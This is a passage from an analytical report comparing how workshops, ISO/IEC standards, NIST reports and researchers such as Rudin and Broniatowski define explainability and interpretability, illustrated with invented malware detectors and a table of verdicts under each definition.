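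| Explainability | policy | Stakeholders can get concise, accessible, sufficient and useful information beyond the system's results |

The two definitions labelled "algorithms" end in almost the same words, but interpretability depends on how easily a person comprehends the system, while explainability depends on what the system can produce. According to one note, explainability methods are one way to achieve interpretability, which is close to Miller's view. According to another, a stakeholder may need training first, so a system can meet the definition even if an untrained person cannot follow it.

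Only the algorithmic definition of explainability contains the word "correctly", which makes faithfulness a requirement. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and Saeed and Omlin's both lack this requirement. The algorithmic definition also requires the system to produce reasons for *its own* behaviour. The invented malware detector outputs only a score. An analyst can work out the reasons from the formula, but on a strict reading the detector is not explainable until someone adds a part that reports them.

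The policy definition is much wider. Its note allows documentation of how developers built the system, a statement of its limitations and basic lessons in algorithms for non-specialists. A company could therefore meet the definition with a good leaflet, without explaining why the detector flagged a particular app. This definition is closer to ETSI's static explicability than to anything in Rudin or Lipton.

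Participants also redefined transparency as the availability to stakeholders of information that is meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable. They considered "truthful" but decided that "faithful" was more appropriate. They noticed a conflict within the definition, because disclosing everything may produce information that nobody can understand.

### The argument continues online

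AI Standards Hub posted the text and invited comments until 1 February. One commenter preferred "trustworthy" to "faithful". Another, who had been at the workshop, thought "truthful" demanded more than "faithful", because it means making the facts apparent and not just representing something honestly. She suggested using both "faithful" and "truthful", and rejected "trustworthy" because being truthful is only one of the things that make people trust a system. Smith replied that he had changed the word to "truthful" for now and added a note about the debate, but the definition posted above the comments still says "faithful".

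Neither word specifies whether the information has to match the model or the world, so a standard that requires truthful information would have to say which. For example, a report that the pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk would be faithful to the model, but it would be false if a doctor read it as a statement about asthma.

In a second exchange, a commenter wanted to separate interpretability more sharply from explainability. He considered a model interpretable if experts in the subject can predict its output for any given input fairly easily, and defined explainability as the use of secondary algorithms to analyse a black box. He linked to papers by Rudin and by Murdoch and colleagues. Rudin supports such a division, but Murdoch and colleagues' definition of interpretation covers both categories.

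Smith promised to present this view to the ISO/IEC working group but expected its experts to object that it does not hold in every case. He thought that whether an explanation is understandable differs in some way from whether an expert can anticipate a prediction.

Predicting a detector's decisions and understanding how it works do not always go together. An analyst who has watched an opaque detector for a year may guess its decisions well with no idea how it reaches them. An analyst who has the formula of a detector with 500 weights may understand how it works but be unable to say, without a calculator, whether a borderline app will pass. Prediction is easier to test than comprehension, however, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed it as one way to measure interpretability. It can serve as a measure without being the whole definition.

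The labels "policy" and "algorithms" had made it possible to keep two definitions of explainability, but the participants had apparently not agreed on what the labels meant. The commenter who had defended "truthful" did not remember much discussion of either word at the workshop, found both narrow, and asked why the other terms had no policy definition. Smith liked the idea of changing "algorithms" to "AI system" and said he would raise "policy" with ISO/IEC.

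The final text was to go to the working group responsible for both standards. At the time of the workshop, the title of the explainability document mentioned only "explainability of ML models and AI systems", but the title of the 2025 draft also includes interpretability. This is weak evidence that the workshop had an influence, because the working group received input from many people.

### Security researchers write requirements

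Unlike these four workshops, a five-day seminar in July 2022 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, was mainly about security. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, reports on this seminar, number 22281, which brought together 24 researchers from universities and companies such as Google, Facebook and Huawei. One of its four themes was explainability, with the questions "What is the relationship between attacks and explanations?" and "Can interpretation be trusted?" The organisers did not define either term. Dagstuhl's description of another seminar on AI and security, number 22412, likewise mentions the difficulty of "interpretability or explainability" as if the terms were interchangeable.

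Konrad Rieck, one of the organisers and one of Drebin's designers, gave a talk on what he jokingly called the curses of explanation methods, which may leave users knowing less about the model than before. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Some depend more on the data than on the model, so they may produce a plausible explanation even for a random model. An attacker can also mislead users by manipulating the explanation along with the prediction.

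Rieck and four others then formed a working group on explainability and security, which concentrated on local explanations. They identified a "semantic gap" between what people expect from an explanation and what a machine learns. Security experts, for example, may expect high-level relationships but receive a list of important bytes. Matching their expectations is not always desirable, because an explanation should reveal when a model relies on an accidental feature of its training data. Sommer and Paxson had already used "semantic gap" in a different sense. At the same seminar, Nedim Šrndić of Huawei used it in a third sense, for the difference between a program's file, which a detector can examine, and its harmful behaviour, which people want to detect.

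The group did not try to define explainability. It proposed six properties that explanation methods for security should have. Completeness, stability and descriptive accuracy resemble the criteria that Nadeem and colleagues recommended. The other three were:

- **Class-specificity.** Explanations of harmless and malicious inputs may rest on different features.
- **Baseline.** A random model should produce a uniform explanation, with no feature standing out.
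- **Smoothness.** A small change in the output should change the explanation a little, and a large change should change it a lot.

The last is an attempt to answer the seminar's question about attacks. When an attacker alters an input slightly, a defender might want the explanation to stay nearly the same, because the input has barely changed. But if that small change reverses the decision, the defender would want the explanation to change visibly and expose the attack. The group resolved this by tying the explanation to the output instead of the input.

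This works if "output" has one meaning, but it could refer to a detector's score or its decision. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0, and an attacker lowers a malicious app's score from 0.1 to −0.1. The score has hardly changed, so a smooth explanation should hardly change either. The decision, however, has gone from "flagged" to "not flagged", the largest change possible. Biggio and colleagues refer to manipulations of "prediction/confidence", which covers both meanings. The proposal made a vague worry testable, but researchers would have to choose one meaning before testing it.

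### Agreeing on how to measure

Three years later, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, 20 researchers in AI and human–computer interaction met at Dagstuhl seminar 25142 to discuss how to evaluate explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that one participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, and that many of these properties were synonymous or overlapping. He recommended that researchers measuring understanding specify whether they mean understanding of the explanation, the output or the model.

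The participants started from an existing list of criteria, which they found too technical, and added definitions of their own. Several of these divide a familiar word:

| Familiar word | Definitions in the report |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Perceived: how far users believe they understand the system. Actual: how accurate their understanding is |
| Trust | Self-reported trust: how much users say they trust the system. Reliance: what they do with its advice |
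| Correctness of an explanation | Fidelity: how accurately it reflects the model's decision-making. Stability: how consistent explanations are for similar inputs or outputs |

Researchers can measure the two kinds of understanding separately and compare them. If most analysts say they understand a detector but cannot predict what it will do, they are overconfident and may rely on it too much.

The participants also found that different uses call for different criteria. In one case study, a hospital has a single free bed in intensive care, and nurses choose a patient before and after seeing an AI's ranking. The proposed experiment would measure whether the nurses rely on the ranking when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. For an auditor checking a system, the participants dropped reliance and chose actual understanding, fidelity, stability and coverage of many cases. They also wanted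 auditors to report trusting the system, which is odd, because a good explanation of an unfair system should make an auditor trust it less. The report includes security among its examples of things that auditors may be unable to check using explanations, since security also depends on where the training data came from.

The seminar's participants agreed less on terminology than its definitions suggest. Participants in the technical discussion preferred "fidelity" to "faithfulness", which sounds like belief or trust, but later lists in the same report use "faithfulness" again, including as both a primary and a secondary measure for improving a model. In a talk at the seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI called an explanation "faithful" if the model, when asked, accepts its facts and inferences. He said that such an explanation need not reflect what the model did, and one that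 doesn't would fail the seminar's definition of fidelity.

Two groups define "stability" differently, so a vendor who advertises "stable explanations" could be claiming either of two properties. In 2022 the security group called a method stable if it always gives the same explanation for the same input and model. Stumpf and colleagues require similar explanations for similar inputs, a property the security group had called "smoothness". A method without any randomness always meets the first definition, but it could still fail the second by giving completely different reasons for two nearly identical apps.

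### What made agreement easier

The results depended on the task as much as on who attended:

| Meeting | Main task | Text that came out | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, reported in 2020 | Align disciplines' notions of explainability | Several definitions and a loose synthesis | A research paper |
| NIST, 2021 | Discuss uses and risks | Themes, no definition | The revision of a NIST draft |
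| AI Standards Hub, 2023 | Amend draft definitions | Definitions of three terms | An ISO/IEC working group |
| Dagstuhl 22281, 2022 | Set directions for secure machine learning | Six required properties | A published report |
| Dagstuhl 25142, 2025 | Standardise evaluation | Criteria and experiment designs | A published report |

The London and NIST workshops both had a draft, but only the London one produced agreed wording. In London, unlike at NIST, the organisers asked people to change the text, and two people in the room could take the result to the committee. Anyone who commented afterwards could still revise the agreed text.

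Splitting a word into narrower terms usually helped workshops agree. People who disagree about what "understanding" means can accept both "perceived understanding" and "actual understanding", because nobody has to give up a meaning. But the original word is then too ambiguous to use alone. After the London workshop, for example, anyone who said "the system is explainable" would have needed to specify "policy" or "algorithms".

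Participants also found it easier to agree on narrow statements than on general ones. Anyone can check whether a method gives the same explanation twice. Replacing "faithful" with "truthful", or "explainability" with "intelligibility", left people arguing about the new word instead. Adjectives such as "sufficient" and "useful" caused the same problem, because people who accept them may still disagree about how much information is sufficient. People widely agreed that explanations depend on context, but someone still has to decide, case by case, what a given context requires.

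The organisers wrote these accounts themselves, and none of them checked whether participants used the agreed wording afterwards. The accounts are therefore better evidence of which definitions people will accept during a workshop than of whether workshops change how people use the terms.

### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

Several of the same security researchers returned to Dagstuhl in November 2025 to discuss large language models. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, lists six working groups, on topics such as privacy, benchmarks and the manipulation of people, but none on explainability. Lorenzo Cavallaro of University College London used "explainable malware analysis" to mean describing in ordinary language what a program does, which does not explain why a detector flagged it.

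Researchers from the two fields met more often in 2026, though mostly to exchange results. According to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, held in Munich on 23–25 March, covered interpretability alongside attacks, defences, privacy and fairness, and Rieck was one of its two programme chairs. A few days later, at Dagstuhl's *Security at the Intersection of Embedded Systems and Machine Learning*, specialists in devices and in models discussed attacks that involve both. Cazzaro's (2026) call for papers, in *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*, announced a meeting in Rome on 17–18 September about making AI-based security tools robust and reliable in practice.

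The closest successor to the earlier definition workshops is ExTraSafe, a workshop on explainability, transparency and safety planned for August 2026 in Bremen. RC Trust's *Making AI understandable safe and trustworthy* (2026) describes it as the first annual meeting of a new working group within the German computer science society. The organisers invited research papers and short pieces meant to start a debate, from AI research, human–AI interaction, law and practical applications. Their questions include how to adapt explanations to different users and how to evaluate whether a system is truly transparent. A group that meets every year could return to any wording it agrees on and check whether anyone uses it, which none of the earlier meetings did. However, the workshop's title refers to safety, a term that security researchers often reserve for failures without an attacker, and none of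 the questions in the announcement concerns people who would read an explanation with harmful intent.

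## How do ISO and NIST define the terms, and why do they differ?

ISO and IEC use one word, "explainability", for whatever helps people understand why an AI system behaves as it does. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means to the person using it. Neither usage matches Rudin's. Much of the difference comes from each body's purpose in writing its definitions.

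### How a draft becomes a specification

ISO and IEC work through technical committees of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. They share a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose working groups draft the texts. A project moves through numbered stages, from preliminary work and a formal proposal to a committee draft, a wider enquiry and publication (ISO, 2025). The national bodies comment and vote along the way, and the drafters revise the text in response.

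The specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, went through these stages slowly. National bodies had until 15 August 2023 to vote and comment on the committee draft. The March 2025 draft still carried a warning that it could change without notice. ISO/IEC (2025) published the final text that September.

ISO issues a technical specification instead of a full International Standard when a subject is still developing, or when it does not yet expect enough agreement. Following one is voluntary. Danish Standards' edition, *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), has the status of "DS-information", and BSI presents the specification as guidance. A law or contract could require a company to follow the specification, but there might be few requirements to meet, because its stated scope is to describe methods that people can use. The definitions may have more influence than the guidance, since other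 organisations can reuse them.

### Two definitions from one committee

SC 42 had already defined explainability in a terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO/IEC (2022) published to give other standards a common vocabulary and to help customers compare products. The standard defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. The explanation should answer "why" without arguing that the system's decision was the best one. ITI (2022), a technology industry association, adopted this definition within months for the sake of "interoperability and alignment".

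The 2025 specification instead defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Almost every part of the definition has changed:

| | 2022 standard | 2025 specification |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Expresses something | Enables people to comprehend something |
| What people learn | The important factors | The reasons |
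| What it concerns | The system's results | The system's behaviour |
| Who has to understand | Humans | A given audience |

Read literally, the 2022 definition excludes the invented malware detector because the detector does not report its own reasons. The London workshop's algorithmic definition of explainability excluded it for the same reason. The 2025 definition allows the audience to work out the reasons instead. An analyst can do this from the detector's published formula, so the formula could be enough. A note confirms that explainability methods include those that enable people to interpret a system, as well as those that produce explanations.

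The same detector may not be explainable to a phone owner who has never heard of app signatures. Under the 2022 definition, a clear sentence about signatures would probably qualify, since some people understand it. The 2025 definition requires someone to name the audience first. It does not specify how many people in that audience must understand the reasons, or how much training they may have.

The specification also uses "behaviour" broadly, to cover any observable effect of how a system decides, including relationships among several decisions and statistical properties of all of them. Suppose the detector flags harmless apps from small developers more often than harmless apps from large ones. That pattern is a behaviour, and the reason might be that small developers seldom have a known publisher's signature. Nobody could learn this from a list of the factors behind one score.

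The 2025 definition no longer includes the word "important". Under the 2022 definition, a critic could object that a complete list of 30,000 weights includes the important factors but fails to pick them out. The critic would now have to show through a test that the audience cannot comprehend the list, which is probably true.

The later definition has not replaced the earlier one. Each applies "for the purposes of this document", and the 2025 specification cites the 2022 standard as an essential reference. The specification attributes its definitions of "stakeholder", "AI system" and "machine learning" to the standard, but not its definition of "explainability". The division of labour within SC 42 may explain the separate definitions. According to DIN (2025), the working group on foundational standards, WG 1, is responsible for the terminology standard, while the cover of the March 2025 draft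 of the specification lists WG 3. Because both definitions still apply, a customer who asks for a system that is "explainable as defined by ISO/IEC" has to say which document they mean.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

ISO/IEC specifies that "reasons" are either rationales or justifications, and builds its definitions of explanation and interpretation on these two terms. A malware detector with two rules illustrates the difference. The detector first flags any app on a list of known malware. If an app is not on the list, the detector flags it only if it sends messages to premium-rate numbers. When an app is on the list and also sends such messages, the detector flags it under the first rule and never reaches the second.

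| Term | Meaning in the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Information, or an analysis of it, on which the system based its decision | The app is on the list |
| Justification | Information, or an analysis of it, that is enough to choose this decision over the alternatives | The app sends messages to premium-rate numbers |
| Explanation | The result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that humans can understand | A sentence that states either of these facts |
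| Interpretation | The result of a human understanding a rationale or justification | What an analyst knows after reading the sentence or studying the rules |

A person or program produces an explanation, whereas an interpretation exists only once somebody has understood. An analyst can reach an interpretation by observing the system, without receiving an explanation. This fits the definition of explainability, which requires comprehension but not an explanation.

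An explanation may express a justification, so it may name a reason that had no effect on the decision. ISO/IEC states that a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption" about which causes affected the system's process. The sentence about premium-rate messages counts as an explanation because it is true, understandable and sufficient to flag the app. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, it would be unfaithful if someone offered it as an account of how the detector reached its result.

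Such a sentence has legitimate uses. The specification mentions users who need to justify their actions to other people. An analyst who has blocked the app may have to defend this to the app's developer, and the premium-rate messages are a good argument whether or not the detector considered them. But the analyst may mistake the justification for a rationale. If the app was on the list by mistake, an analyst who received only the sentence about messages would not discover the error, and the next app listed by mistake might be harmless.

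It is less clear how far a justification may depart from how the system works. A note ties justifications to "causes", meaning circumstances that can lead the system to a given decision. The three-feature detector has no feature for premium-rate numbers, so on a strict reading such a number cannot cause the detector to flag a message and cannot justify its decision. But the specification's list of possible causes is only illustrative, and its main definition of justification requires only that the information be sufficient for choosing the decision. On this looser reading, any good argument for the result would count, including one that an analyst or a language model thought of afterwards.

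The specification gives three examples of what explainability can achieve. Two of them, identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and ensuring that the system decided for the right reasons, require a rationale, because a justification may not have influenced the system. The third is strengthening confidence in the system, which a persuasive justification could do even when the confidence is undeserved. An annex in the March 2025 draft lists excessive persuasion as a concern, along with over-interpretation and risks to security and privacy.

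The specification does not define faithfulness among its 30 terms. The closest term is "behavioural accuracy", which measures how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. For example, the surrogate that judged apps by their store would have perfect behavioural accuracy on its own collection.

The specification's "simulatability" is also weaker than Lipton's, which requires a person to be able to work through the whole model. The specification only requires people to be able to apply "the provided information" in their heads to obtain the output. If that information is a short summary of a neural network, people may be able to simulate the summary but not the network.

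ISO/IEC does mention faithfulness when it discusses what different people need. A system's developers can change it, so they benefit from explanations of its inner workings. End users may not understand those explanations, and may prefer to hear about things they can control. An explanation for end users can therefore put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the inner workings. This is harmless when the explanation only leaves out some of the true reasons. For example, the three-feature detector could tell the unsigned app's developer only about the missing signature, which is a true reason that the developer can act on. But the wording also allows an explanation to be made less accurate so that it is easier to understand, and the section doesn't limit how much accuracy may be lost.

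### A title with two words and a text with one

The specification's full title includes "explainability and interpretability", but the text does not define "interpretability" alone. It defines "interpretation" and "intrinsic interpretability", the property of a model whose criteria and decision process are in an intelligible form. Everything else comes under explainability, which ISO/IEC calls an umbrella term. The overview says that some people call this whole concept interpretability and use "explainability" differently, but that the document does not make that kind of distinction.

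The tracked changes in the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 replace "explainability of" in the title with "explainability and interpretability of", without giving a reason. The change may be meant to help people find the document. According to the introduction, its aim is to help people comply with regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another", and someone whose regulator has asked for interpretability would be more likely to find it under the new title.

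ISO/IEC's umbrella term includes analysis and visualisation methods as well as explanations that the system itself gives, but excludes transparency and AI literacy. ISO/IEC also leaves it to others to describe and classify data analytics tools and fairness frameworks, though these may help people understand a system.

Even among AI users, the scenarios involve different needs. A judge may want to know whether to use a risk assessment tool for future bail cases, which calls for a global explanation, or how reliable its score is in one case, which calls for a local one. A doctor may want to overrule an unusual diagnosis, or may have to tell a patient about a serious illness. A biologist may hope to discover new causes of a known disease by analysing health data, an aim close to Murdoch and colleagues' definition of interpretable machine learning, which is about gaining knowledge from data.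 These people would gain little from learning that a system is "explainable" unless they also knew what it could explain to them.

### The published wording and the workshop's wording

The London workshop of January 2023 had worked on an early draft of the same specification and produced three definitions where the published text has one:

| | Who has to do what | Does it require correct reasons? |
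|---|---|---|
| Workshop, interpretability of algorithms | A stakeholder comprehends the system's aim and reasons, easily and promptly | not stated |
| Workshop, explainability of algorithms | The system produces the reasons, correctly and promptly | yes |
| Workshop, explainability in policy | Stakeholders can get useful information beyond the results | not stated |
| Published specification, explainability | The system enables an audience to comprehend the reasons | not stated |

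The published definition of explainability is closest to the workshop's definition of interpretability, because both depend on what people understand. The published definition has no equivalent of "promptly" or "correctly", so it does not require faithfulness. The workshop's policy definition allowed basic lessons in algorithms for non-specialists, but the published text excludes these as AI literacy.

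The dispute over "faithful" and "truthful" was about transparency, and the specification's definition of that term uses neither word. SC 42 changed only one verb in the 2022 wording. The definition now requires communicating appropriate information about the system, while the 2022 standard required only making it available.

These comparisons cannot show whether the workshop had any effect, since experts in many countries had two more years to change the text.

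### The psychological case for two words

NIST has mostly given explainability and interpretability different meanings. Broniatowski (2021) argues for this most fully in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, published as NIST Internal Report 8367. He defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, often meant to help someone who wants to improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences.

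His simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic. A driver can act on the interpretation without understanding fuel flow, but the mechanic needs to know what the program detected.

A medical example shows how much explanation and interpretation can differ. A system recommends that a doctor not prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection because it estimates only a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial. To explain the advice, the system could list its variables, such as fever, cough and swollen tonsils, along with their weights and the resulting sum. To interpret the advice, it would state that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, may have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

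The model in this example contains no information about side effects or resistance. That information comes from medical knowledge, so nobody could check the interpretation by inspecting the model's weights. Interpretability in Broniatowski's sense is therefore largely independent of faithfulness to the model. An interpretation could be medically correct even if the model reached its probability for a bad reason.

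The boundary between explanation and interpretation is less clear in Broniatowski's example about renting a home, in which a system rejects an applicant who has no rental history. The explanation is a set of coefficients that gives a probability below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because of the missing history and should establish one. But Broniatowski also describes a human assessor who gives the missing history as a causal explanation, along with why landlords care about it. The same fact can therefore be part of an explanation or of an interpretation. Under ISO/IEC's specification, it would be a rationale either way, provided that it affected the decision.

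### The experiments behind it

The argument rests on Fuzzy-Trace Theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people who see a number form several mental representations of it at once. One is verbatim and preserves the detail, and others are "gists", which keep only the meaning that matters. Someone planning a day at the beach may see an hourly rainfall forecast and conclude that there is essentially no chance of rain. People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still distinguishes their options.

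On this theory, people mentally represent the details and the gist in parallel, rather than working out the gist from the details afterwards. Someone could therefore have a correct interpretation without an explanation, or follow an explanation without seeing what it means for them. This is Broniatowski's main reason for treating interpretability and explainability as distinct requirements.

His report presents no new experiments. It reviews published studies, including some of his own work with colleagues, and most of them did not involve machine learning:

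- In studies of medical decisions, experienced doctors relied on simple categories of risk, and could choose the right treatment even when their numerical probabilities were wrong.
- People who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a questionnaire, were more likely to answer differently worded versions of the same risky choice consistently.
- Displays that emphasised the gist of information increased people's trust, confidence and understanding.

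He also cites a few experiments with AI. In one preprint, a leading explanation method did not help people retrieve the right number, but a more accurate AI system did. In another experiment, showing participants a model with only a few features did not make their predictions more accurate, and it may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information to deal with. A third study found that users with a background in computer science were more likely to consider a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked.

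This evidence gives good reason to doubt that one detailed account will suit everyone, but it is weaker support for two separate requirements. Broniatowski cites only preliminary data for the claim that interpretation and explanation are different processes. He also often says that he is drawing an analogy when he applies findings about reading stories or weighing medical risks to reading a model's output. Even if people form two representations, designers may not need to provide two kinds of output. A developer who knows the subject can often get the meaning from a technical explanation. In Broniatowski's example, an analyst reads the rental model's equation and notices that the rental history contributed most.

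Greater trust also doesn't show that people made better decisions. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example might trust a plausible explanation more because it was easy to understand, and make a worse decision as a result.

One of Broniatowski's examples shows how a gist can mislead an expert. He imagines four classifiers for malicious online accounts, one of which has a precision of 100%, meaning every account it flags is malicious. In his view, an experienced modeller would find this "too good to be true" and suspect that the classifier had recognised only a very small number of cases. But his table gives the same classifier a recall of 71.6%, so it found most of the malicious accounts. The expert's suspicion would be wrong unless the test contained very few malicious accounts. It would justify checking the test, but not rejecting the classifier.

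### NIST's four principles

NIST's report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, came out in September 2021. It is the final version of the draft that NIST had discussed at its January workshop, and Broniatowski is one of its authors. Instead of a single definition, it sets out four properties of an explainable system:

| Principle | Requirement | How the invented detector could meet it |
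|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | It lists each feature's contribution |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | It gives phone owners a plain sentence |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how its process works | The sentence names only features that affected the score |
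| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions for which it was designed, and when it is confident enough in its output | It declines to judge a program written for a different kind of device |

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a useless or false explanation would meet it. The second and third principles set those standards, and a system can meet one and fail the other. For example, the sentence about premium-rate messages would be meaningful to a phone owner but would not accurately describe the three-feature detector. ISO/IEC's definition, like the second principle, requires the audience to comprehend the reasons, but it leaves out the third principle by allowing justifications.

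The fourth principle has little to do with giving reasons. A detector that refused to judge unfamiliar programs would satisfy it without explaining anything. The principle belongs with the question "When do you fail?" from DARPA's list, which people also counted as part of explainability.

The four principles do not depend on Broniatowski's distinction. The report calls a model "self-interpretable" when people can read the model itself as the explanation. This usage is much closer to Rudin's than to Broniatowski's, so NIST published two different senses of "interpretable" within a few months.

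### From a draft taxonomy to the framework

In October 2021 NIST published a draft taxonomy of AI risk for comment. It grouped the sources of risk into technical design, the way people perceive a system, and guiding policies and principles. Explainability and interpretability both came under perception. Explainability depended on whether people could easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability on whether they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. Accuracy came under technical design, because developers can measure it without testing what people understand.

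The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST published in January 2023 for voluntary use, kept the two meanings but dropped the idea that both are matters of perception. It describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". The wording follows Broniatowski closely, and the framework refers readers to his report and to the four principles.

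The framework also matches three terms to the questions they can answer: what happened in the system (transparency), how it made a decision (explainability), and why it did so and what this means to the user (interpretability). ISO/IEC's 2022 standard had assigned "why" to explainability, so the question "Why did the detector flag this app?" concerns explainability under that standard but interpretability under NIST's framework.

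The two definitions may also lead to different answers. For ISO/IEC, the answer would be the important factors, such as the text messages and the unknown server. An interpretation in NIST's sense would add that the app might run up charges or leak data, so the phone's owner would be safer not installing it. The NIST framework's wording is too brief to settle whether the factors alone would be enough, since they also answer "why".

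The framework defines the two words separately but lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI. It recommends a different remedy for each problem. Developers can deal with a lack of explainability by describing how the system works, in terms that suit the user's role and knowledge. They can often deal with a lack of interpretability by saying why the system made a particular prediction or recommendation.

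### Revisions under way

SC 42 is amending its 2022 terminology standard. Voting on a first draft amendment closed on 18 November 2025. DIN describes the draft as adding terms for generative AI and does not mention explainability. An ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue entry lists March 2027 as the publication date for the European version. A second amendment has been in progress since October 2025, but its published record does not give a subject. The 2022 definition therefore remains in use alongside the 2025 definition, whose standard is still in its first edition.

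In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The directive did not mention explainability or interpretability.

### Different jobs for the definitions

ISO/IEC's specification is for people who have to meet a requirement written by someone else. A bank might face a rule that uses the word "explainable" and a hospital might face one that uses "interpretable", and both might need the same methods. An umbrella term lets ISO/IEC present those methods together without first deciding what each regulator meant. The document later makes the distinctions that the term leaves out, classifying explanations by their scope, completeness, depth and the expertise of their audience.

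Broniatowski writes for people who set requirements and design systems to meet them. If developers and users need different things, a single requirement allows a company to satisfy one group and neglect the other. A bank could give its engineers excellent debugging tools and still send its customers letters they can't understand. Using separate terms for the two needs makes this omission visible, and he hopes standards bodies can then develop separate measures for each.

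ISO/IEC distinguishes developers, who want to know about the system's inner workings, from end users, who want information they can understand and act on. This is nearly the same division that NIST makes between explainability and interpretability, but ISO/IEC treats it as a difference in what stakeholders want from explainability.

American credit law shows what each approach can miss. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored". A justification in ISO/IEC's sense would not be enough, because it may include factors the lender did not consider, so a bank that relied on the specification's definition of "explanation" could break the rule. An interpretation in NIST's sense might also fail, if it covered what the refusal meant for applicants but not what the bank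 had scored. The rule requires an accurate account of the process, like an explanation in Broniatowski's sense, but short enough for a customer.

### Where both conflict with Rudin

Rudin calls a model interpretable when its developers have constrained its form, while an explanation, in her usage, is usually a second model that imitates an opaque one. She uses the two words to tell developers which kind of system to build. Under ISO/IEC's umbrella term, both kinds can be explainable, so a company could follow the specification by pairing a neural network with a surrogate, the combination Rudin warns against. Her distinction appears in the specification only as the difference between intrinsic interpretability and an opaque box.

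The conflict with NIST is more confusing, because the two terms nearly swap meanings. Broniatowski notes that linear models and others with readable rules seem to fit Rudin's definition of interpretability. By his own definitions, their readability helps with explainability, since it shows how the model works. He doubts that they are interpretable to most users, who may lack the training to understand a rule list or a set of weights. In his example, experts could read the pneumonia model, so they found the strange effect of asthma and could correct the model or decide not to trust it, but this still did not tell a doctor how to treat the patient.

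Rudin partly answers this. Her definition mentions usefulness to someone and consistency with knowledge of the field, so a model that nobody in the field could use would be a poor example of it. Three rules about age, sex and past offences are also easier for a judge to relate to a case than the weights of a neural network. But a short list of rules does not show the judge what to do with the prediction, and Broniatowski wants interpretability to fill that gap.

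Rudin and Broniatowski largely agree about surrogates but use the word "explanation" in opposite ways. Broniatowski objects that LIME describes a simpler model whose results only correlate with those of the original. Rudin thinks this is what most people mean by an explanation and avoids explanations for that reason, while Broniatowski doubts that LIME explains the original model at all.

| What people receive | ISO/IEC, 2025 | NIST | Rudin |
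|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose workings they can read | explainability, through intrinsic interpretability | explainability | interpretability |
| A second model that imitates an opaque one | explainability, through a post hoc explanation | at best an aid to explainability | explanation |
| The meaning of a result for their own decision | covered only if it conveys reasons | interpretability | no separate term |

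If the phone company asks for an "interpretable" malware detector, a supplier who followed NIST could therefore offer a neural network with clear advice about what each warning means. The company could not use ISO/IEC's specification to settle whether this met its request, because the specification has no separate definition of "interpretability".

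## Does the choice of definition change the verdict on a system?

The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on a system. Suppose that the phone company looking for an "interpretable" malware detector receives four offers:

- The first is the invented detector with three features. The company's analysts have the formula, but the detector itself outputs only a score and a decision.
- The second is a sum of 500,000 named features, about as many as Drebin had. With each alert, it lists the features that changed the score most in either direction.
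- The third is a deep neural network with a built-in SHAP tool, which gives each feature's contribution to the score. Nobody has tested how faithful these attributions are.
- The fourth is a language model that reads an app, answers "malware" or "harmless", and then writes its reasons. For one app it writes that the app messages premium-rate numbers, which could run up charges, so the owner should not install it. The facts it states about apps are true, but nobody has tested whether they influenced its answers.

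The verdicts below are this report's own, based on the assumption that the explanations are for malware analysts. None of the authors or standards bodies has assessed these detectors.

| Definition | Three-feature sum | Sum of 500,000 features | Network with attributions | Language model with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | yes | no | no | no |
| Rudin, interpretable | yes | depends | no | no |
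| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | no | yes | depends | depends |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | yes | yes | depends | yes |
| NIST, explainability | yes | yes | depends | no |
| NIST, interpretability | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| ETSI, explicability | depends | depends | depends | depends |

No detector meets every definition. The three-feature sum meets Rudin's definition but not the one in ISO/IEC 22989, and the language model meets only one of NIST's two definitions.

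### A readable detector that does not explain itself

The three-feature sum fails ISO/IEC 22989 on a literal reading, because the detector does not itself express the factors behind its results. A supplier could object that the published formula expresses them, but that formula came from the company rather than from the detector.

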